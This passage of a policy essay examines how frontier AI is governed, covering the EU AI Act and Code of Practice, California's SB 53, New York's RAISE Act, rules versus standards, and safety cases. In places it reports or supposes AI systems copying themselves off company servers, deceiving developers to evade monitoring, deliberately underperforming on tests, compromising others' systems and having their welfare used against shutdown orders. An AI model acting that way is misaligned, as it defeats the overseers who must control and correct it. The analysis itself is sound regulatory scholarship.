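A legislature can decide without everyone agreeing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Voters can remove politicians who choose badly, and the losing side can try again.

However, a parliament answers only to its own voters, while a frontier model's failure could hurt people in countries that had no say. A majority may also support something oppressive at home. Gabriel argues that governing a territory cannot by itself give anyone the right to decide how to use AI there.

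Voting also has a more technical problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three parties of equal size rank the three kinds of commitment like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | Preventing catastrophe | Protecting rights | Sharing power |
| Party 2 | Protecting rights | Sharing power | Preventing catastrophe |
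| Party 3 | Sharing power | Preventing catastrophe | Protecting rights |

Parties 1 and 3 prefer preventing catastrophe to protecting rights. Parties 1 and 2 prefer protecting rights to sharing power. But parties 2 and 3 prefer sharing power to preventing catastrophe, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Real parliaments may rarely be this evenly split, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a vote as a simple measure of what the public values.

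### What polls can justify

Polls suggest that Americans want more regulation. In September 2026, 86% of US adults polled for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

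Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on how the question is asked. In the summer of 2025, Verasight told 1,509 US adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% supported the idea and 16% did not. A year later, Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what US companies should do. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. People seem unlikely to have become more relaxed about AI during a year in which AI agents went rogue, so the middle option probably explains most of the difference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

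Public support for a superintelligence ban is even harder to infer from a poll. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence, but someone can oppose a project without wanting to make it a crime. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute is an advocacy group, and few people seem likely to ask for AI without an off switch.

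Polls like these can justify putting AI on the legislative agenda, and they make it hard to argue that the public would resent safety rules. But they cannot justify a particular clause, because they don't ask about that level of detail. Most Americans want human control, for example, but the pollsters did not ask whether having someone read a weekly summary counts as control. A poll also cannot show that the majority is right, especially about what it owes to a minority.

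### Asking better-informed citizens

A citizens' assembly is an attempt to find out what people would think if they had time to study a question. Organisers usually choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population, and experts brief the members before they deliberate. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

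California tried a looser approach in May 2026, when it invited every resident to give views on AI. The strongest support was for holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026)). Because the participants volunteered, they may not be typical Californians.

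The main objection to an assembly is that voters don't elect its members and can't remove them. Whoever picks the experts and words the question also has a lot of influence. Assemblies seem to work best when a more accountable body makes the final decision. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. A global assembly would have no referendum or parliament to make that decision.

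Legislation is probably the best of the four answers, with human rights as a limit on what a majority can do and assemblies as a source of advice. It at least produces a decision that courts can apply and voters can reverse.

### Does the law owe anything to AI systems?

All of these answers assume that only human interests count. Gabriel asks whether the interests of "nonhuman animals and other forms of sentient life" might matter too. If an AI system could suffer, there would be a case for a law against making it suffer needlessly, but there is no accepted test for whether an AI system can suffer.

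Some legislatures have already refused to treat AI as a *legal person*, meaning an entity that can hold rights and duties of its own and can sue or be sued. In 2022 Idaho passed a law denying personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Legal personhood does not depend on being able to feel pain, since companies have it. There is a good reason to deny it to AI whether or not AI can suffer. A developer might otherwise blame its product for a disaster, and the product would have no money to pay the victims.

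However, denying AI personhood does not settle whether people have duties towards it. Idaho's law denies personhood to both AI and animals, yet Idaho punishes people for cruelty to animals. A legislature could protect AI in the same way, by placing a duty on the developer without giving the system rights.

Human rights law offers little help in deciding whether the law should protect AI systems, and there is no consensus on the question. The veil of ignorance, where people choose rules without knowing who they will be, only restates the problem, because one would first have to know whether those people might turn out to be AI systems. A legislature can make the decision, but only humans can vote, and humans would bear the burden of any protection. Animals are in the same position, and the law protects them only as far as enough people care about them.

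A duty to AI systems could also conflict with preventing a catastrophe. If switching a model off counted as harming it, a company could cite the model's welfare to contest a regulator's shutdown order. Any such duty should therefore exempt shutdowns, and for now it should probably cover only cheap precautions. Legislators should also avoid deciding by statute whether AI systems are sentient. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare them "nonsentient", a much stronger claim than that they are not legal persons, and one a legislature has no way to check.

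## How does a moral principle become a legal duty?

The European Union has turned a set of moral principles into law. In 2019 a group of experts published seven ethical requirements for AI. The AI Act drew on them, and a Code of Practice later explained what the Act requires of companies with the most capable models. In the process, the requirement for human oversight became two quite different sets of duties.

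### The principle

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 to write ethics guidelines. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the Commission had no plans for a new law at the time. The group published a first draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019), in April 2019. The guidelines list seven requirements. The first is human agency and oversight, and the others cover accountability, transparency, technical robustness and safety, fairness and non-discrimination, privacy and the handling of data, and the well-being of society and the environment.

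The experts derived the first requirement from a moral principle, respect for human autonomy. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes their view that AI systems should "support human autonomy and decision-making" and allow for human oversight. They described three forms of oversight. A human can be *in the loop*, able to intervene in every decision, or *on the loop*, watching the system as it runs. A human *in command* decides whether, when and how to use the system, and monitors its wider effects on society. The choice would depend on the use and its risks.

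None of this was legally binding. Companies tested the group's assessment questions in the second half of 2019, and in July 2020 the group published the final version, a checklist that developers could complete and keep to themselves.

In Smuha's account, the Commission changed its mind about legislation because the experts had pointed out gaps in existing law, campaigners wanted mandatory duties, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a draft Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a text in December 2023. Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, treats the draft as an example of "norm diffusion", in which norms written by engineers, companies and researchers pass into domestic law without a treaty. Burri, who helped write one of the ethics documents, thought the norms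 were still vague when this happened, so legislators had to make most of the hard decisions themselves.

### The protected interest

Legislators decided that the EU's AI Act would protect health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The limits of the EU's powers partly shaped this choice. The EU can set common rules for products in its single market, and it feared that member states would otherwise pass conflicting AI laws. Smuha describes the Act as essentially a product safety law.

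This changed the reason for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's article on oversight, gives its aim as to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The experts had wanted oversight because they believed people should run their own lives, but in the Act it is closer to a safety device. The difference would matter if software became safer than the people watching it. The safety argument for human involvement would then weaken, but someone who cares about autonomy, or who agrees with Chesterman that a human should answer for certain decisions, would still want a person involved. Some of the original principle survives in the Act, though, because fundamental rights include human dignity.

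### The risk

The guidelines covered all AI, but legislators sorted AI by the harm it could do. As Smuha explains, the Act bans some practices, such as harmful manipulation and certain ways of scoring people on their social behaviour. It sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which are parts of regulated products such as cars and medical devices, or tools for sensitive decisions such as hiring. It sets transparency duties for chatbots and deepfake generators. It adds no duties for most other software, so human oversight of a film recommender is still voluntary.

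The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, France, Germany and Italy proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead. The final Act contains a few duties for these models and leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Extra duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation.

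The extra duties are in Article 55, which requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (text published online by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group). The article does not mention loss of control. One of the Act's *recitals*, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without imposing duties, does mention problems of control, and the Code's drafters built on it.

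These drafters were independent experts appointed by the Commission. They worked for nine months and took several rounds of comments from companies, campaigners and other experts. Their final text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every company signing it must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which is the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

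The Code's definition of "loss of control" is much more useful than "humans must stay in control". If a model failed to respond to one shutdown command in ten, for example, its developer could hardly claim to shut it down reliably. But Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that officials still lack a shared understanding of "loss of control" that they could act on. For instance, the Code's definition does not settle whether a company has lost control of a model that it could switch off but cannot afford to.

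The drafters gave less weight to other dangers, such as discrimination, concentration of power, and harm to privacy or the environment. A company must consider these when it lists its own risks, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. It must analyse the four named risks in every case.

### The responsible party

The guidelines described what "AI systems" should do, whereas the Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for its design. The Code also identifies who holds its duties, which begin with the words "Signatories will".

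Article 14 divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider either builds oversight into the system, where technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. If a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, for example, the provider has to make it possible to overrule a score, and the bank has to assign someone with the training and authority to do so.

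The Code also assigns responsibilities inside the company. It recommends that a board committee oversee how systemic risk is handled, and that the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, should monitor them, and an audit team should check the whole arrangement for the board. This way, the person who most wants to release a model is not the only one judging whether it is safe. The commitment still needed further explanation, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a full report on how to interpret it, with a detailed checklist.

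### The required conduct

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" it, and halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Some of this comes almost directly from the guidelines, in which a human in command could decide how to use a system "in any particular situation", a phrase Article 14 repeats. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law may exempt police and border control.

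The Act drops the overseer's wider job of watching the effects on society and keeps mostly a duty to make oversight possible, which it qualifies with "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on a computer's output, but knowing about a bias does not remove it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, nobody has to comply with Article 14 until December 2027 at the earliest.

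Article 55 already applies. It requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't mention overseers or stop buttons. The provider must also report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Code makes "adequate" more definite by requiring a company to plan for threats that include an attack by about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

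The Code sets out a procedure for managing the risk of loss of control. Suppose a developer has a model that can do AI research by itself. The developer must write scenarios in which people lose control of the model, such as one where it copies itself to a server outside the company, and then test whether the model is able and inclined to do such things. The developer must also define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, though it can do so in words such as "unlikely" and "high". Finally, it decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin because tests can miss things. If the risk is too high, the developer has to withhold or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

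Companies that sign the Code commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Anthropic dropped a similar promise to pause from its own policy in February 2026, but it has also signed the Code, and it cannot change that commitment by itself. It can still choose its own criteria for acceptable risk, provided that it can justify them.

A company must complete the full assessment before it puts a model on the market, but until then it can run lighter tests unless they reveal a reason for more. This also leaves a gap, because a model can cause harm while it is still being tested, as OpenAI agents did in 2026 when they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

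### The evidence of compliance

The main evidence is a *Model Report*, which the company normally gives to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, by the day of release. In it, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion and how it decided to go ahead. The company must include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each, so that officials can form their own view. It must also include any reports by outside evaluators, or justify not having used one. The company generally updates the report on its most capable models every six months and keeps technical documentation for ten years.

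The AI Office also receives the company's full safety framework and a log of how and why the company has changed it. Zhu found that companies' public explanations of such changes have often been unclear, so the log should give officials better information. The public may see much less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

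After a serious incident, the company must make a first report within a few days of learning that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
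| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines rely on companies to report themselves. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

The Code lists the level of human oversight as one of the sources of risk. If the company that left several hundred agents running for a month with hardly anyone watching had signed the Code, the AI Office could therefore ask for its assessment of what the agents might do with so little supervision. The company would clearly be in trouble if it had no assessment. If it had made one and judged the risk acceptable, it would have to defend its reasons, and it might succeed.

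The Code is voluntary, so breaking it is not automatically illegal. The binding duty is in Article 55, and following the Code is one way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act (Euronews, 2025). A provider outside the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission can fine any provider that breaches its duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). This is an effective way to make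 a voluntary code more binding, because a company that refuses the Code has to persuade the regulator that its own method is as good.

### What became of the seven requirements

The experts called the seven items on their list "requirements". In *Recital 27* of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, legislators acknowledged the experts' work but called the items "non-binding ethical principles" and encouraged developers to use them for voluntary standards. Other provisions of the Act still made parts of most of the seven items legally binding.

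| Requirement in 2019 | What became binding, and for whom | What stayed mostly voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must make oversight possible; providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks, including loss of control if they follow the Code | Supporting people's autonomy in general |
| Technical robustness and safety | Providers of high-risk systems must ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; providers of systemic-risk models must test and secure them | Robustness of low-risk systems |
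| Privacy and data governance | Providers of high-risk systems must control the quality of their data; older privacy law binds everyone who handles personal data | Data quality in low-risk systems |
| Transparency | Providers of high-risk systems must inform deployers; chatbot makers must disclose that users are dealing with AI; general-purpose model providers must document their models | Explaining most low-risk systems |
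| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Providers of high-risk systems must check their data; public bodies and some lenders and insurers must assess effects on rights | Diverse design teams and consulting the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | General-purpose model providers must document energy use | Nearly everything else |
| Accountability | Providers of high-risk systems must keep records and register them; anyone can complain to an authority | Outside audits of most systems |

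Requirements survived best when engineers already knew how to test or document them. A regulator can check a log or a cybersecurity measure without settling any large moral question. The requirement for societal and environmental well-being survived least well. The experts had wanted AI to benefit "all human beings, including future generations", but nobody turned that into a duty on a named company. This may have been sensible, since a judge could hardly decide whether a hiring tool benefits future generations. But legislators also chose not to set narrower duties, such as a limit on energy use.

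The principle of fairness also lost some of its content when it became law, though less visibly. The law mostly requires providers to look for bias in their data and certain deployers to consider people's rights. It does not specify which of the conflicting statistical definitions of fairness to use, so a provider that meets its legal duties may still have to choose one itself.

### Who fills in the details?

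For high-risk systems, many of the details will come from *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, the authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A company can use another method, but it then has to prove that the method is good enough, so most will probably follow the standard. Burri describes how the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, and ISO, the international standards organisation, had begun moving from publishing ethical principles to drafting technical standards before the Act. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued its own advice on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

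Standards for human oversight are hard to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool passes a checklist because it has an override button, a manual and a trained overseer. Inspectors then run an experiment in which they slip 20 wrongful rejections into a batch of 200 applications, and the overseer catches six. Whoever sets the pass mark is making a partly moral decision about how many people may wrongly lose the chance of a job.

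Companies have tried to influence such decisions at every stage. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, complained in 2019 that industry members had insisted on dropping the phrase "red lines" for uses such as autonomous weapons and citizen scoring. Companies also commented on each draft of the Code. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final version has 10, though much of the reduction probably came from merging commitments. When the Code appeared, Meta objected that it contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that Meta cited a "Stop the Clock" petition from 40 large businesses.

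Industry did not simply get its way. Some companies had wanted a law from the start. Legislators also banned some kinds of social scoring despite the argument over red lines, although they left military AI out of the Act.

Critics object that nobody elected the people who write the standards or the Code. Most campaign groups cannot afford to send staff to years of technical meetings, as large companies can. From the industry side, Meta similarly accuses the drafters of adding duties that legislators never approved.

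Defenders can reply that elected politicians chose the interests to protect and the main duties, and that a parliament is poorly suited to writing test procedures. The Commission requests the standards and can decline to recognise a poor one. The Code also needed its endorsement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission's guidelines on these models are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In 2024 that court confirmed that harmonised standards are part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that had been behind a paywall.

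This is a good reason to let engineers decide how a stop button should work, but a weaker reason to let them decide how often an overseer may fail. It hardly applies to deciding how much risk of losing control is acceptable. Neither the legislators nor the Code's drafters set a numerical limit on that risk. Two companies could both estimate the yearly risk at one in 10,000, and one could accept it while the other did not, yet both could comply if they gave decent reasons. The people exposed to the risk would have had no say in either decision, which is a strong argument for an elected body to set the limit.

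## Should the law set precise rules or general standards?

A legislature that wanted to cap the risk of losing control of a model could set a numerical limit, such as a yearly chance of one in 10,000. It could instead tell companies to keep the risk as low as is reasonable, and let inspectors and judges decide later what that means. Lawyers call the numerical limit a *rule* and the general instruction a *standard*. They differ in whether lawmakers settle what the law requires before anyone acts or leave it to be settled when someone applies the law to a case.

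Road law uses both precise rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, and general standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. A driver who passes a school at 45 km/h in thick fog keeps to the limit but is not driving reasonably. Driving at 55 km/h on an empty road at dawn breaks the limit but may still be reasonable.

| Subject | As a rule | As a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Do not exceed 50 km/h | Drive reasonably |
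| Reporting | Report a serious AI incident within 72 hours | Report serious AI incidents promptly |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop every copy of a model within an hour | Keep adequate control of the model |
| Release | Do not release a model that fails a named test | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |

A regulator can enforce both precise rules and general standards, so an "enforceable rule" in the wider sense may be a standard. The word "standard" has another meaning in the EU's "harmonised standards", which are technical documents written by engineers. Many of their clauses are rules.

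### What each form costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice largely as a question of cost. Rules take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply. To set a speed limit, officials first study roads and accidents, but drivers then only have to read a sign. A standard such as "drive reasonably" is quick to write, but every driver and court then has to interpret it. A rule therefore suits conduct that happens often, because one investigation serves thousands of cases.

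Suppose a rule costs 10 to write and 0.1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 2 to write and 0.5 to apply (the units are invented). After *n* applications, the rule has cost 10 + 0.1*n* and the standard 2 + 0.5*n*, so the rule becomes cheaper after 20 applications. Now suppose the technology changes so much that officials have to write the rule three times, while the standard can stay as written. The rule now costs 30 + 0.1*n* and becomes cheaper only after 70 applications.

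| Applications | Rule, written once | Rule, written three times | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 31 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 32 | 12 |
| 70 | 17 | 37 | 37 |
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 52 |

The calculation is close because few companies build frontier models. If twelve developers each applied the law to two new models a year, there would be 24 applications a year. On these figures, a rule would have to last about a year to pay for itself, so it would fall short if officials had to replace it after six months.

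A rule can be complex. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when that detail is decided. A speed limit could vary with the road, the weather and the vehicle and still be a rule. A more detailed rule covers fewer harmless cases and misses fewer dangerous ones, but it takes more effort to work out.

The sum above leaves out a good deal, including the value of fair warning. A company fined under a standard may find out only at the hearing what it should have done, which seems unjust even if the system as a whole is cheap. Kaplow does note the practical point that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

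The sum also leaves out companies' attempts to game the law. If a duty begins at a certain amount of training computation, a company can stay just below that amount. A standard is harder to avoid in this way, but companies know much better than the regulator what a precaution would cost them, so they can exaggerate the cost and argue that the precaution was unreasonable.

For frontier AI, the most important factor missing from a comparison of drafting costs is probably the harm that a bad rule or an unclear standard could allow. A catastrophe would far outweigh the cost of drafting either one. To prevent a catastrophe, a standard needs a regulator who can apply it before the model does damage, rather than a court that applies it afterwards.

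### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators start with standards, which it calls principles, and move towards rules. At first, governments would require developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping frontier systems safe and secure, and would write rules only where they already know enough to do so. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how companies interpret the principles, while governments urgently recruit people who can do that work. Regulation would probably become more rule-based over time.

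A rule written too early can lock in a flawed method. A legislator in 2023 might have thought it sensible to require "reinforcement learning from human feedback", in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. It was the leading way to make chatbots behave. But the method can also train a model to please whoever is grading it, and a law that named it would have obliged companies to keep using it even after they had found something better.

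Schuett and colleagues recommend different levels of detail for different safety practices. They consider nine, including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated material, and ask how specific each requirement could be and who should specify it. This is sensible because setting a deadline for reporting an accident requires much less technical knowledge than setting a pass mark for a test of deception.

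Their proposal depends on seven assumptions, and they accept that someone who rejects these might prefer more rules from the start. The first four are that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The other three are that regulators have little expertise or information, that regulators are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

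The assumption about incentives has held up well, as Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause suggests. The assumption about new practices is weaker than in 2024. Companies now have several years of experience with safety frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out a procedure for assessing risks, so regulators have more to draw on when writing rules.

The proposal assumes that regulators lack expertise, yet principles need a more skilled regulator than rules do, because somebody has to decide whether a company's interpretation is good enough. If a government passed the principles but put off the hiring, companies would interpret the principles for themselves, much as they do with an ethics code. Governments tend to hire late. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that New York's office for frontier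 AI had just found its first full-time employee, a little over three months before enforcement was due to begin.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI in Britain. It adds little independent support, since Markus Anderljung co-wrote both papers and both came largely from the same Oxford research centre.

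### Making companies follow their own plans

A legislature can also require each company to write a safety plan and punish it for not following the plan. Scholars call this *meta-regulation* because the state regulates how companies regulate themselves. The statute lists the topics the plan must cover, and the company writes the content. The company can update its plan without waiting for a new law, and an official only has to check whether the company followed its plan, which is much easier than deciding what would have been reasonable.

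California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, works mainly this way. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act applies to *frontier developers*, defined as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties fall only on *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

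Legislators originally set that figure at $100 million. They raised it to address opposition and also dropped a provision that would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The words "comply with" turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally.

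The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This partly addresses the problem Zhu found, that companies weakened commitments without clearly telling anyone. However, the Act does not define what counts as a good justification, so it might be enough for a company to say that its competitors are moving faster.

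With each new model, a frontier developer must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

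SB 53 defines *catastrophic risk* with a mixture of rule and standard. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which a court would have to interpret. It must also concern a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

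A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a theft of model weights or a loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

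This leaves out some alarming events. Suppose the company with several hundred unattended agents is a large frontier developer, and the agents do $300 million of damage to other firms' computers without hurting anyone. SB 53 probably doesn't require the company to report this unless the agents also deceived the company. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured no one either, so a duty to report it might depend on the deception clause.

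Some of SB 53's strongest provisions protect whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish or contractually silence an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

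A large developer that fails to publish or report, makes a forbidden statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Whether that would deter a company depends on its chance of being caught as well as the size of the penalty. The Act sets no penalty, or "or else" in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, for smaller frontier developers that fail to publish a report or disclose an incident.

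### How New York's law differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to a standard. The original bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, required large developers to have a written safety protocol before deploying a model and prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought it much closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

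The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original provisions and adopts SB 53's definitions and most of its duties, often word for word. It drops the ban on unreasonable risk. It also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In other respects, New York's law is stricter than California's.

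| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened |
| What the framework must do | Describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten |
| Registration | None | Large developers must file a statement and share the cost of oversight |
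| Power to add detail later | Very limited; a state department advises the legislature on definitions | A state office can make regulations and consider further reporting duties |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protections | None in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The power to make regulations may matter more than the shorter deadline. It would let New York do roughly what Schuett and colleagues recommend, which is to start with general headings and fill in requirements as officials learn. An earlier version of California's bill gave the attorney general a narrower power to adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed it. New York's office also has an early chance to learn about developers and their work through registration. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit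 to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large developers have until 1 January to register.

### Safety cases

Under both state laws, a company must describe how it manages risk and then do what it described, but it does not have to show that its model is safe enough. A *safety case* would fill that gap. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

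For a frontier model, the main claim might be that releasing it will not significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, one of which might be that the model cannot give the necessary help. To support that claim with test results, the developer would have to argue that the testers had drawn out the model's full ability and that the model had not deliberately underperformed. If the model can give such help, the developer would have to argue instead that its safeguards stop people from getting it. An inspector who doubted any step could ask for more evidence before the release.

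A safety case therefore works like a standard that a company must meet in advance. It puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the most information, without tying it to any one test. The EU's Code provides for something similar in its Model Report.

The method has failed badly in some industries. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A company that has already announced a launch date could easily make the same mistake. Frontier AI also lacks the decades of accident data that engineers have for aircraft and oil platforms, so some steps in the argument would depend on little more than expert opinion.

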